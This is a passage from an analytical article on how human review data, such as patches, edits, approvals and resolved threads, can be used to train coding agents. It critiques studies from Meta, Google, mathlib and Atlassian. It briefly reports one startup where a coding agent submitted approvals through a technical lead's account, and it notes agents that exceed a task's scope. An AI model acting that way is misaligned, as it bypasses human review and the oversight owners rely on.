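Contract workers spent 14 weeks expanding the human-labelled set to 18,000 pairs. Maddila and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on 7,500 of the labels and used it to select another 46,000 pairs, which took less than a day. In a test on 700 pairs, 88% of those it selected were good according to the human labels, and it found 75% of the good ones. At that precision, about 5,500 of the 46,000 would be bad pairs. Maddila and colleagues argue that a large enough dataset can make up for a slight drop in quality. (They don't make clear whether the 18,000 include pairs that the workers rejected, which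 the small model would have needed as counterexamples.)

They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the 2,900 expert-checked pairs to make SmallLSFT, and on all 64,000 labelled and selected pairs to make LargeLSFT. They compared both with GPT-4o, which had no special training on Meta's code.

### What 18 examples can show

The offline test had 206 pairs, which senior engineers had checked in a similar way. A patch counted as an exact match if it made the file identical to the engineer's version. GPT-4o had 122 exact matches (59%), SmallLSFT 130 (63%) and LargeLSFT 140 (68%).

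LargeLSFT and GPT-4o were tested on the same examples, so the strength of this evidence depends on how often each succeeded where the other failed, which the paper doesn't report. If LargeLSFT alone matched 38 examples and GPT-4o alone matched 20, that would be fairly good evidence of a real difference, but a split of 60 to 42, which has the same gap, would be much weaker evidence. Some of the gain may also come from learning the patch format, since LargeLSFT failed to produce a usable patch only once, compared with five times for GPT-4o and six for SmallLSFT.

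It is also unclear how much the review pairs contributed. Both fine-tuned models had first trained on Meta's internal code, which gave them an advantage over GPT-4o before they trained on any review comments. In one example from the paper, a reviewer wants the code to check whether a dictionary contains a key. GPT-4o's patch works but uses an outdated PHP function, while the fine-tuned models use features of Hack, the PHP-like language Meta uses for much of its code. A model could learn those features from the code alone. To isolate the value of the pairs, Maddila and colleagues would have needed a model trained on the internal code but not on the pairs. SmallLSFT and LargeLSFT are easier to compare with each other, though LargeLSFT could also process about eight times as much text at once.

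Maddila and colleagues call exact match a lower bound on accuracy, because two correct patches can use different variable names. It usually is, but a model that reproduces a bug in the engineer's patch also scores a match. Comparing the 68% with CodeReviewer's 30% would also mean little, because Meta's experts had already removed unclear comments and mismatched patches from the test.

### The trial that slowed reviewers down

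Meta also ran a randomised trial from October 17 to November 21, 2024, in which one group saw patches suggested by GPT-4o and the control group saw none. With the suggestions, code changes spent 5.5% longer in review. Reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at the changes, according to the results table (5.5% in the text). The total time from publishing a change to closing it rose by 3.0%, which could be due to chance.

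Feedback from engineers suggested that this happened because reviewers felt they had to check the AI's patch before accepting the change. Normally a reviewer writes a comment and the author revises the code, but here each comment could give the reviewer more code to read.

Meta therefore collapsed the suggestions on the reviewer's screen and kept showing them to authors. In a second randomised trial, the same three times were 0.4%, 1.2% and 0.3% longer than in the control group, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A small slowdown is possible, and the paper gives no confidence intervals to show how large it could be. Collapsing the suggestions for reviewers seems to have had little effect on authors, who applied patches for 10.7% of actionable comments in the first trial and 10.5% in the second.

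These trials are good evidence about the drawbacks of showing suggestions, because both groups worked during the same weeks. They can't show whether training on review comments helps, because they compared GPT-4o's suggestions with no suggestions.

Google made the opposite choice and showed reviewers the suggestions first. This gave authors better suggestions, but Frömmgen and colleagues don't report how much of reviewers' time it took. Maddila and colleagues suspect that the burden is significant.

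### Rollouts without a control group

Meta then gave the fine-tuned models to all its engineers, SmallLSFT from December 18, 2024 to January 14, 2025 and LargeLSFT from February 1 to March 2. The main measure was the applied rate, the share of actionable comments for which the author used the AI's patch. Another model classified comments as actionable if they called for a code change. In the table, GPT-4o's live rates come from the second trial, and the share of patches shown is calculated from the two applied rates below it.

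| Measure | GPT-4o | SmallLSFT | LargeLSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review pairs used in fine-tuning | none | 2,900 | 64,000 |
| Exact match on the offline test | 59.2% | 63.1% | 68.0% |
| Patches shown, out of actionable comments | 49.5% | 58.5% | 68.7% |
| Patches applied, out of actionable comments | 10.53% | 16.13% | 19.75% |
| Patches applied, out of patches shown | 21.27% | 27.55% | 28.74% |

The paper gives inconsistent baselines. Its introduction says that authors accepted GPT-4o's patches 13% of the time, but the results table gives 10.71% and 10.53% for the two trials, and the conclusion repeats 10.5%. The introduction also puts SmallLSFT's improvement at 1.25 percentage points, which doesn't follow from either baseline. The table's figures are the ones to use, and they imply gains of 5.6 points for SmallLSFT and 9.2 for LargeLSFT.

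Statistical tests make it very unlikely that these gains are sampling noise. But the models ran in different months, and no comparison group kept using the old model. SmallLSFT's period included Christmas and New Year, when engineers may work on different things. By February, engineers had also had more time to get used to the tool. However, GPT-4o's rate hardly changed between the two trials, despite the redesign, so the applied rate doesn't seem to change much without a change of model. The models probably account for a good part of the gains, but the exact share is unknown.

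The table also shows that LargeLSFT's 3.6-point advantage over SmallLSFT in overall applied rate came mostly from having more patches to show code authors. Meta showed authors a patch only if it built and passed the style checks and tests, or if the reviewer approved it. LargeLSFT had a patch to show for 68.7% of actionable comments, compared with 58.5% for SmallLSFT. Once authors saw a patch, they were only slightly more likely to apply it if it came from LargeLSFT (28.74% versus 27.55%). If the share shown had stayed at 58.5%, the overall applied rate would have risen to only about 16.8%.

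### Applied edits and repaired faults

Neither company's applied rate measures whether the edits were correct. Suppose a tool reads the comment about zero and suggests returning `None` when the setting is 0, because many Python libraries use `None` to mean "no timeout". The author agrees and applies the edit. If the rest of the project expects a 0, the edit has replaced one bug with another, but it still counts as a success in the log. Meta's checks wouldn't catch the new bug, because the project's tests never try a setting of zero.

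Correct suggestions can count as failures too. Meta's engineers often copied suggestions into their editors by hand, so the company searched the final code for exact copies at the expected lines. This search misses a suggestion if an author moves the code or renames a variable, for example to follow the project's naming convention.

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, cites Google's 7.5% to argue that applying an edit is different from resolving the reviewer's concern. In one example, a reviewer notices that a function accepts a quantity of −3, although quantities must be positive. A later edit rejects negative numbers but still allows zero, so it passes a test of the reviewer's example while fixing only part of the problem.

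The different measures also make it hard to compare tools. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) lists several outcomes that industrial studies treat as signs of usefulness, including edits used in production, time to close a thread and later code changes. Maddila and colleagues compare their applied rate of about 19% with Google's 15%, but they don't claim to have the better model. Their rate is a share of actionable comments, while Google's is a share of confident suggestions.

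Neither company reports checking a sample of applied edits for bugs. One useful check would be to randomly sample applied and unapplied suggestions and write a test for each reviewer's concern. That would show how often engineers apply bad edits and ignore good ones, and whether the applied rate is reliable enough to train on.

### Four hundred rewrites

More recently, both companies have asked engineers to produce training examples deliberately. Mann reports in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* that a Meta vice president asked engineers across the company to write at least one code change a week for review and use in its models. Google has published a measured result from a much smaller effort.

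*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes Transform Code, a tool in Google's code editor. The programmer selects code and types an instruction, such as "add tests". This task differs from answering a review comment, but both require the model to turn a short request into an edit.

The model often made unrelated changes, such as fixing a typo elsewhere, and deleted code that the programmer hadn't finished. Tabachnyk and colleagues attribute this to the training targets, which were finished code that had passed review. Code in an editor is often half-written, and a model trained only on finished code may treat the unfinished parts as mistakes. Training on merged patches could cause the same problem in a coding agent that works alongside a person.

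To correct this, volunteers who rejected a suggestion could record the edit they wanted instead. A manual check then removed rewrites with unrelated changes or missing context. Google's comment-resolution model had also used engineers' rewrites of its suggestions, but combined them with many other ingredients and had no separate result for them. This time the engineers ran an A/B test in which some users got a model fine-tuned on about 400 rewrites while others got a model without that fine-tuning. The acceptance rate was 63% with the fine-tuning and 55% without it.

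This test is better evidence for the value of human corrections than Meta's rollouts, because a change in season or in engineers' habits can't explain the difference. It still measures acceptance, not correctness. The control model was given nothing in place of the 400 examples, so the test can't show whether the model needed corrections of its own mistakes or would have gained as much from any 400 edits to half-written code.

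Tabachnyk and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on about 200 curated examples that combined edits with conversation, but acceptance fell slightly in the A/B test.

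## What people change in AI-written patches, and why

An edit alone is weak evidence that a coding agent failed, although training on corrections treats the difference between the agent's patch and the merged one as evidence of what the agent did wrong. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, developers revised 45.1% of the merged PRs they made with Claude Code and 41.5% of their other merged PRs, so much of the revision may simply reflect how these developers work. With samples of this size, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points in the agent's favor to 10 points against it.

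The revisions were substantial in both groups. The median revised PR gained two commits. These commits changed 94% as many lines as the original submission for agent PRs and 121% as many for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Watanabe and colleagues count a PR as unrevised if it had only one commit when maintainers merged it. This misses any corrections a developer makes to Claude's code before committing it, and it counts follow-up commits she had planned from the start as revisions. Claude also co-authored about a third of the later commits, so not all of them are human corrections. The sample covers only PRs that carried Claude Code's signature in the tool's first nine weeks, and leaves out PRs that were still open. Some of the comparison PRs may contain undeclared AI code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

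In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) counted only commits by developers in 6,819 accepted PRs by Claude Code, Copilot, Codex and Cursor. Their results table shows that developers added commits to 24% of the PRs. A project's most active contributors did so slightly more often (28.3%) than the others (23.5%). These figures need some caution because the method section gives 4,339 PRs with developer changes while the table gives 1,653, and because the researchers attributed every commit without an agent's signature to a developer.

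### What the edits and comments were about

Watanabe and colleagues sorted the later commits in all 214 revised agent PRs by type. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) is the largest study of what reviewers ask for. Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 inline comments on 3,177 PRs from AIDev into 12 themes. They derived the themes with topic-modelling software and GPT-5, then used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to label each comment. Gemma gave usable labels for 19,007 of them.

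The table shows both sets of results. A revised PR could have several types of edit, while each comment had only one theme.

| Type | Revised PRs with such an edit | Inline comments |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 47.7% | no separate theme |
| Feature | 15.4% | 38.5%, including functional correctness |
| Documentation | 29.0% | 11.4% |
| Restructuring | 27.1% | 14% |
| Style | 23.4% | 10.3% |
| Housekeeping and dependencies | 21.0% | 3.3% |
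| Tests | 16.4% | just over 5% |
| Build settings | 14.0% | 2.5% |
| Automated checks and deployment | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| Performance | 1.4% | nearly 1% |
| Undoing a change | no separate type | 10% |
| Security | no separate type | 2.9% |

Bug fixes are the most common type of edit, but fewer than half of the revised PRs had one. In one PR, a developer made a failed file operation a fatal error instead of a warning, so that the program would not continue with corrupted data. That looks like a correction of the agent's work, but other edits are harder to blame on the agent. Developers extended one agent's basic tool for posting review comments so that a comment could cover several lines, and in another project someone raised the version number for a new release. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found that developers also add commits to resolve conflicts with other changes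 to the same code.

Watanabe and colleagues didn't categorize the revisions to the human-written comparison PRs, so we can't tell whether agents' patches need bug fixes more often than people's.

We also can't tell from the types why someone made an edit. The labelling scheme behind the types in the table, which Koh, Walkinshaw and Shin (2026) discuss in *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits*, mixes two kinds of category. "Fix" and "refactor" describe a purpose, while "docs" and "test" describe what was changed. So a test the task required but the agent forgot gets the same label as one the maintainer thought of later.

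Haider and Zimmermann's largest theme has a worse problem, since it combines functional correctness with new features. It would include both "this turns 0 into 30" and "could it also read the timeout from an environment variable?", so the 38.5% is not an estimate of how often reviewers point out errors. Cynthia and colleagues sorted 340 comments by hand into categories that separate these cases better. Functional problems made up 24.9% of the comments by the most active contributors and 18.3% of those by others. More than half of each group's comments were about how easy the code would be to understand and change.

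Part of the difference may come from who wrote the comments. Cynthia and colleagues removed bot comments, while Haider and Zimmermann don't mention doing so. In a different sample, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agent PRs.

Haider and Zimmermann's sample leaves out every PR without inline comments, more than nine in ten of the 33,596 PRs in their source collection. The sample also has no human-written PRs for comparison. Gemma's labels matched one researcher's on 78.6% of 571 comments, so about a fifth of all the labels may be wrong.

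Their comparison of accepted and rejected PRs is useful for anyone who collects corrections. Documentation was the main theme in 12.5% of accepted PRs but only 6.4% of rejected ones. Security was the main theme in 3.1% of accepted PRs and 5.6% of rejected ones. Rejected PRs rarely have a corrected version, so a dataset of corrections will contain too many documentation edits and too few security fixes compared with what reviewers actually raised. (The security difference could be a fluke, because the researchers tested many themes without adjusting for it.)

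### Tangled changes

The percentages for revised PRs add up to about 200%, so the average revised PR had about two types of edit. Researchers call a commit that combines edits with different purposes a tangled change, a term from a 2013 study by Herzig and Zeller. The maintainer's commit in the timeout PR is an example.

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, measured how much of a typical bug-fixing commit fixes the bug. They took 3,498 such commits from 28 Java projects and had four people label every changed line, accepting a label if at least three agreed. Between 17% and 32% of the changes repaired the bug, and most of the others were to tests and documentation. In production code, the part of a project that users run, 66% to 87% of the changes repaired the bug.

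A dataset builder could therefore remove most of the unrelated edits by ignoring tests and documentation, but up to a third of the remaining changes would still not be repairs. The filter would also discard corrections that add tests the task asked for and the agent didn't write. Herbold and colleagues cite work by Kirinuki and colleagues, who found that the changes most often tangled with others were logging (like the log line in the timeout PR), input checks and restructuring.

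These commits come from human developers, and fix-up commits on agent PRs may differ. The agents' own patches are often tangled too. Watanabe and colleagues found that 39.9% of the agent PRs they classified had several purposes, compared with 12.2% of the human ones, so a reviewer may be revising several pieces of work at once.

### Separating corrections from other edits

Someone who wants to train only on genuine corrections has to untangle the edits. No single check does this reliably, but several can be combined:

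1. Split the difference between the agent's version and the merged version into changes that someone could have made independently.
2. Link each change to a review comment or to the text of the task.
3. Remove one change at a time from the merged version and run the tests.
4. Check each change against the project's written rules, as they stood when the agent started work.
5. Have two people label a sample independently.
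6. Label a change "undecidable" if the evidence doesn't settle the question, and leave it out of the training data.

In the timeout PR, even the split takes some work. GitHub shows the three changes together, as two removed lines and six added ones. The log line prints a variable called `value`, which the maintainer introduced when she wrote the `None` test. To remove that test and keep the other two changes, someone has to write a version that never existed:

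```python
def read_timeout(cfg):
    value = cfg.get("timeout") or 30
    log.info("timeout: %s", value)
    return value
```

The checks then give these results:

| Check | `None` test | Rename to `read_timeout` | Log line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to a comment or the task | Reviewer's comment | Neither | Neither |
| Existing tests, with the change removed | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| New test for zero, with the change removed | Fails | Passes, if it accepts both names | Passes |
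| Written project rule | Not needed | Depends on the project | None |
| Label | Genuine correction | Broken rule or taste | Scope change |

The existing tests are misleading about both the bug fix and the rename. They don't cover zero, so they pass without the `None` check and the fix looks unnecessary. They also call `read_timeout`, so they all fail when someone restores the old name, which makes the rename look essential. To judge both changes correctly, someone has to write a test for zero based on the reviewer's comment and let the tests accept either name.

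The rename is harder to classify. If the project has a style guide that the agent could read, and the guide requires the `read_` prefix, the agent failed to follow an instruction. If the convention exists only in the maintainers' heads, the rename is a matter of taste as far as the agent is concerned. (Projects vary a great deal in how much they write down.)

### Where the procedure fails

The procedure works on the `None` test because the reviewer left a comment, but people also fix faults without commenting. *Towards Automated Classification of Code Review Feedback to Support Analytics* (Turzo, Faysal and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Beller and colleagues that 10% to 22% of the changes made during review had no connection to any comment. If a maintainer silently repairs a race condition that no test covers, the checks give the same results as for the log line. Calling every unexplained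 edit a scope change would discard some of the most valuable corrections, which is one reason to have an "undecidable" label.

When a requirement is unstated, labellers may agree that the code had to change but disagree about whether the agent was at fault. For example, if a task makes 30 the default for a setting and the agent's code also applies that default when the setting is 0, one labeller might say that the agent clearly failed, because 0 is not a missing setting. Another might say that the agent had no way to know that 0 was valid. It would help to ask labellers separately whether the code needed the change and whether the agent could have known about the requirement.

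Sometimes a fix depends on restructuring. In one of Watanabe and colleagues' examples, a reviewer moved duplicated start-up code into a shared module and improved its error handling. Undoing the move would also undo the better error handling, so a test for errors would mark the whole edit as a repair. Tests can also miss repairs when a maintainer fixes the same fault in two places. Removing either fix alone leaves the tests passing, so both look unnecessary. Testing every combination of changes would reveal this, but ten changes have 1,024 combinations.

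*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found in a survey that developers step in mainly when an agent departs from the intent, scope or direction of the task. If an agent adds an unrequested feature and the maintainer deletes it, the deletion is a scope change that the agent caused. The dataset should record such deletions separately from cases in which the maintainer adds something new, because the agent can learn from the deletions to stay within the task.

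### How well labellers agree

Since so much depends on judgment, a dataset builder needs to know whether two people give the same labels. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people label 100 edits, and each calls 40 of them genuine corrections. They both label the same 30 edits "correction" and the same 50 "other", so their observed agreement is 80%. By chance, both would choose "correction" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases and "other" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, for a total expected agreement of 52%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58.

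Now suppose each person finds only 10 corrections, and they never pick the same edit. Their raw agreement is still 80%, because they both label 80 of the 100 edits "other". But chance agreement is now 82%, so kappa is −0.11.

Kappa measures agreement between labellers, corrected for chance. By convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Turzo and colleagues reached 0.68 when they sorted review comments into 17 categories. Watanabe and colleagues agreed on 68.5% of the reasons for rejecting agent PRs, but their kappa was only 0.49. Chance agreement was high because maintainers had closed 59 of the 92 rejected PRs without explanation, and the labellers put these in the same category. The study's finding that PRs mostly failed because of project circumstances is therefore based only on the minority with a visible reason. The labellers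 agreed on 64.1% of labels for the types of revision, and they didn't calculate kappa for these because one PR could have several types.

Labellers can become more consistent with practice. Cynthia and colleagues started with a kappa of 0.71 on 40 review comments, discussed their disagreements, and reached 0.845 when they labelled the same comments again. The second score is inflated because they had just discussed the answers, but they also reached 0.825 on the main sample. Kappa measures consistency, not accuracy, so two people who treat every rename as a correction will agree perfectly about renames even if some of those labels are wrong.

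The "undecidable" class may be large. Herbold and colleagues found no consensus on 14.3% of the changed lines in production code, mostly because people disagreed about whether a line was part of the bug fix. Herzig and Zeller couldn't decide whether 2,498 of 3,047 bug-fixing commits were tangled. Leaving such cases out makes the labels cleaner but favors changes that are easy to separate. In a similar check, Meta's experts reviewed comment-patch pairs by hand and rejected two in five.

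### How well automatic tools do

People can't label millions of edits by hand, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *Atomizer* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to describe the purpose of each change and group changes with the same purpose, then used the same model in a second role to check the groups. In C# projects, it put 57% of changed statements in the right group, compared with 50.5% for the best earlier tool. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 made almost no difference. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

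The task is hard because edits with different purposes can involve the same variable. One real commit in the paper removed the word `const` from a variable's declaration to stop a compiler warning, and also corrected a mistyped function name. Tools that rely on connections within the code grouped the two edits together because both involved that variable. The timeout PR has the same difficulty, because the log line uses the variable from the bug fix.

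The 57% comes from artificial commits, which earlier researchers made by combining two or three separate ones. The correct way to separate the changes is therefore known, but real tangled edits may be more interwoven. The system also doesn't identify which group of changes repairs a failure to do the task.

Koh and colleagues' models identify the purposes in a commit, but not the lines that belong to each. The researchers also tested the models on artificial commits. Including the commit message reduced the share of wrong labels by up to 31%, which is further evidence that written explanations help to interpret edits.

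Turzo and colleagues trained a classifier to sort review comments into five groups, such as functional problems, restructuring and documentation. It was 59.3% accurate on comments from a single project. Labeling every comment "restructuring" would have been 33% accurate. An earlier tool by Fregnan and colleagues, which classifies the changes made in response to review, did worse when Turzo and colleagues retrained it on the same comments.

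The theory section's case for corrections was based on someone who wrongly flags only 5% of sound patches. These studies give no evidence that automatic tools come close to that rate, so for now a developer would need people to check at least a sample.

### What a model learns if every edit counts as an error

If every edit counted as a mistake by the agent, its error rate on merged PRs would be 45% by Watanabe and colleagues' figures, although only 21% of those PRs had a bug fix after the first commit. The other revised PRs would count as failures because someone improved the documentation, changed the style or released a new version.

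Training would then penalize the model for missing requirements that weren't in its task. The timeout task doesn't mention logging, so the model can't infer from it which maintainers want a log line. Suppose an agent never writes log lines, and maintainers add one to 100 of its 1,000 patches. A model that imitates the merged versions learns to add a log line about 10% of the time, more or less at random. Its choice then matches the maintainer's in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of patches, compared with 90% for the original agent.

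Preference training could do more damage. In 100 pairs, the preferred version has a log line and the rejected version doesn't. In the other 900, neither version has one, so those pairs provide no direct evidence against logging. Training therefore pushes the model towards adding a log line everywhere, although nine in ten maintainers didn't want one. A model trained this way on many kinds of scope change could learn to do more than the task asks, which is one reason developers step in.

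Missing project knowledge has a similar effect. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent PRs named an existing part of the project outside the patch. One reviewer, for example, pointed to a function in another file that people used more often for the same job. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. The pattern was similar for human PRs, so people seem to need these pointers too.

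Some of these edits can still make fair training examples if the developer adds the missing requirement to the task. If the instructions include "log the value", the agent should have written the log line, and a model can learn to follow the request without learning to log everywhere. But the developer has to take the added words from the reviewer's comment or a written rule. Deriving them from the merged patch would turn every edit, including the maintainer's mistakes, into a requirement.

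## What approvals, silence and resolved threads say

Most agent PRs contain neither a reviewer's explanation nor a human edit. Some have marks that take less effort to leave, such as an approval or a resolved thread, and others have nothing. A developer could use these marks to label far more code than comments and edits cover. But the same mark can come from very different situations, and the record rarely shows which.

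### Approvals

GitHub stores the same approval however carefully the reviewer read the code. In the timeout example, the reviewer could have approved the agent's first version of `get_timeout` because she read it closely but missed the problem with zero, because she trusted the person who submitted it and only glanced at the code, or because she had ten PRs waiting and rushed through them all.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patches are faulty. Reviewers read half of the patches closely, approving 40% of the faulty ones and 95% of the sound ones, and approve the other half unread. That makes 920 approvals, 140 of them for faulty patches, so about 15% of approved patches are faulty, compared with 20% of all patches. Of the patches approved after close reading, just under 10% are faulty.

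Trust is hard to measure separately from skill. Spangher and colleagues collected PRs from mathlib, the main mathematics library for Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Project members got 94% of their PRs merged, while outsiders got 28%. Maintainers may trust members more, but members presumably also know the project better. Part of the gap could also come from labeling, if GitHub relabels outsiders as contributors once their first PR is merged.

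Merge times give some evidence of hasty review. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent PRs merged in under a minute, which is too little time to review much code. But the share was 42.9% for Codex, 2.9% for Claude and 0.1% for Copilot, so Codex accounts for nearly all of these merges. Its users may have read the code in Codex's own interface before opening the PR, where GitHub couldn't record it.

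Many merges also need no second person. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters themselves merged 77.5% of the agent PRs that were merged, compared with 57.6% of the human PRs. Even an approval from a second account may not be a person's. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) reports that at one startup with mandatory review, 27% of merges had only approvals that a coding agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found 21 PRs, out of 29,585, that a bot account had merged without any recorded review. The record would be the same whether a person had set up automatic merging after passing tests or an agent had decided to merge.

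Some projects hardly use GitHub's approval fields. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) explains that a mathlib reviewer approves a PR by commenting "maintainer merge". A maintainer makes the final decision, and a bot called bors merges the PR. About one in three merged PRs had a reviewer's approval beforehand. Spangher and colleagues had to search PR titles for "[Merged by Bors]" as well as check GitHub's merge field to find the merged PRs. In their larger collection from many projects, 66 PRs that bors had merged carried the label "rejected".

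Formal requests for changes are just as misleading in mathlib, where the lack of one doesn't mean that maintainers were happy with the first version. Reviewers asked for changes in line comments instead. Although 99.4% of merged PRs had no formal request, about half of all PRs had at least one thread of line comments.

### Silence

A PR may have no comments because it has no fault worth mentioning, because nobody read it, or because the reviewer had no time to write. Some reviewers discuss the code elsewhere, for example in a chat.

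*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* counts how often each kind of reviewer left recorded activity on PRs in AIDev. In the table, "shared projects" are those with both agent and human PRs in the sample.

| Recorded review | Agent PRs, all projects | Agent PRs, shared projects | Human PRs, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
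| By at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Number of PRs | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

The 61.4% covers agent PRs with no recorded review of any kind. Including PRs that only AI agents reviewed brings the share with no recorded human review to 84%. The study counts a PR as unreviewed if someone approved it without commenting, so both figures overstate neglect to an unknown degree.

Whether people review a PR depends more on the project than on whether an agent wrote the code. In projects with both agent and human PRs, people reviewed the two about equally often. Outside those projects, 74% of agent PRs had no recorded review. A developer who treats silence as a sign of good code would therefore mostly reward agents for working in projects where few people comment.

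Human comments aren't always reviews either. On agent PRs, 28% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, and 7% were commands to other automated tools. The remaining 65% include remarks like "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me), which the researchers could not reliably separate from real evaluation.

Most accepted PRs have no review comments either. Cynthia and colleagues found comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent PRs, or 22%. Those PRs had 9,403 comments, but only 2,735 remained after the researchers removed acknowledgements, comments in other languages, and comments from bots or from people outside their study. If silence counted as evidence of good code, the 5,318 PRs without comments would all qualify. Some of them may have been merged without being read or tested, since a project's less active contributors were more likely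 to merge agent PRs without running any automated checks.

More reviewer comments can make a merge more or less likely, depending on whether a human or an agent wrote the PR. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human PRs and 2.8% lower odds for agent PRs. A long discussion may show that people want the change when a human wrote it, but how much the code needs fixing when an agent did.

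### Silent merges and silent rejections

Spangher and colleagues tried using silence as a quality label for mathlib, calling a PR good if it had no line-comment threads. They abandoned the label because it was circular. It was defined by the absence of complaints, so checking it against reviewers' complaints could only confirm the definition.

They then compared merged PRs with rejected ones, focusing on 8,494 PRs that proposed new features since the start of 2025. Maintainers did not merge 985 of these, and 504 of the 985 had no review threads. The most common reasons for closing the 504 were a conflict with other changes (30%), another PR that had to be merged first (29%), unfinished work (20%) and a move to a fork (15%).

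None of these reasons is a judgment on the mathematics, so the researchers dropped the 504 PRs from their data. They say that no maintainer had read the code. That may be too strong, because an earlier filter had kept only PRs with a review, a thread or at least two general comments. Each of the 504 therefore had some activity, although it may have come from bots.

They kept the silent merges as good examples. This is reasonable for mathlib, where every merge needs a maintainer's decision. Lean also checks the proofs, and *Growing Mathlib* notes that a proof is correct and complete if it compiles without placeholders. Neither safeguard applies when someone submits an agent's patch to a project with few tests and merges it alone.

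### Preferences that are hard to put into words

Lean checks the proofs in mathlib, so the maintainers must be judging other things, such as whether a result belongs in the library and fits its conventions. Language models have difficulty predicting these judgments. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *MathlibPR* that models and agents struggle to distinguish PRs that are ready to merge from others that also build but needed revision or were never merged.

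Spangher and colleagues divide judgments like these into parts:

preference = verifiable part + articulable part + tacit part + noise

A program can check the verifiable part, for example by running tests. Checking the articulable part takes a reader, but someone can write down what to look for, such as "this change has a single purpose". The tacit part is the agreement among people that no written criterion captures but a model can learn from examples. Noise includes chance and personal taste.

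To measure the parts, the researchers train three models to predict people's decisions. The first uses only the results of program checks. The second adds scores that a language model assigned using written criteria, and the full model also uses the text itself. The researchers compare the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen accepted item above a randomly chosen rejected one. They first subtract 0.5 from each AUC, because random guessing gives 0.5.

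On Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions, the person who asked a question can accept one answer. The model that used only program checks predicted the accepted answer with an AUC of 0.639. Adding written criteria raised the AUC to 0.717, and the full model reached 0.764, which is 0.264 above guessing (0.5). Program checks account for 0.139 of that gain (53%), written criteria for 0.078 (30%), and the tacit part for 0.047 (18%).

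The tacit share was 8% to 26% across the mathematics tasks, close to the 8% to 28% for software. This share is what remained after the researchers ruled out other explanations, including missing criteria and weak models, and they don't claim to have proved that it is tacit knowledge.

There is much less evidence about merge decisions. The full model was unstable on mathlib, where 94% of the PRs in the cleaned data had merged, so the tacit share could not be estimated there. After adjusting for topic, program checks had an AUC of 0.635 on mathlib, while the written criteria had an AUC of about 0.48, which is no better than guessing. Adding a profile of the proof commands used in each patch raised the checks' AUC to 0.680. The criteria the researchers could put into words evidently missed what mathlib's maintainers cared about.

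For PRs from 594 GitHub projects, the checks and criteria together reached 0.632, while a project's usual merge rate alone reached 0.706. Knowing which project someone submitted a patch to was more useful than everything the researchers had measured about the patch. They withheld the full model's result for this task because they had trained that model in a non-standard way, so the range for software seems to come from other tasks, such as choosing answers on Stack Overflow.

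### Resolved threads

A thread can come to be marked resolved in at least four ways. The table shows each one for the reviewer's comment that the timeout function turns 0 into 30.

| What happened | Possible last reply | State of the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody fixed it | "Done." | Gone |
| The author argued against it | "Nobody sets this to 0." | Still there, if the author is wrong |
| They postponed it | "I've opened an issue for this." | Still there |
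| Somebody tidied up before merging | None | Unknown |

GitHub marks the thread as resolved in every row. Projects that block merging until all conversations are resolved give people a reason to mark threads as resolved without doing anything else. No published study seems to have measured how common each history is, including how often "resolved" means "fixed". Google's "Done" filter probably helped because it kept mostly threads with the history in the first row.

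The replies are therefore worth keeping. If the author shows that a comment was mistaken, the thread records why the original code was right, which is useful training data in itself.

### Atlassian's comment ranker

Atlassian, which runs the code-hosting site Bitbucket, has a review agent that uses a language model to write comments on PRs. A smaller model, the comment ranker, selects which ones to post. Atlassian trained the ranker on more than 53,000 of the agent's comments from its own engineers' PRs. Instead of relying on button clicks, it counted a comment as useful if the PR's author later changed the line that the comment referred to.

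This label is easy to collect, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives. Suppose the agent comments "Add a docstring" on the line `def get_timeout(cfg):`. The author ignores the advice but renames the function to `read_timeout`. The comment still counts as useful because the line changed, so this is a false positive.

Now suppose the agent correctly comments on the `return` line that 0 becomes 30. The author agrees but fixes the problem in another file, by making the program that loads the settings replace 0 with infinity. The `return` line doesn't change, so the comment counts as useless, which is a false negative.

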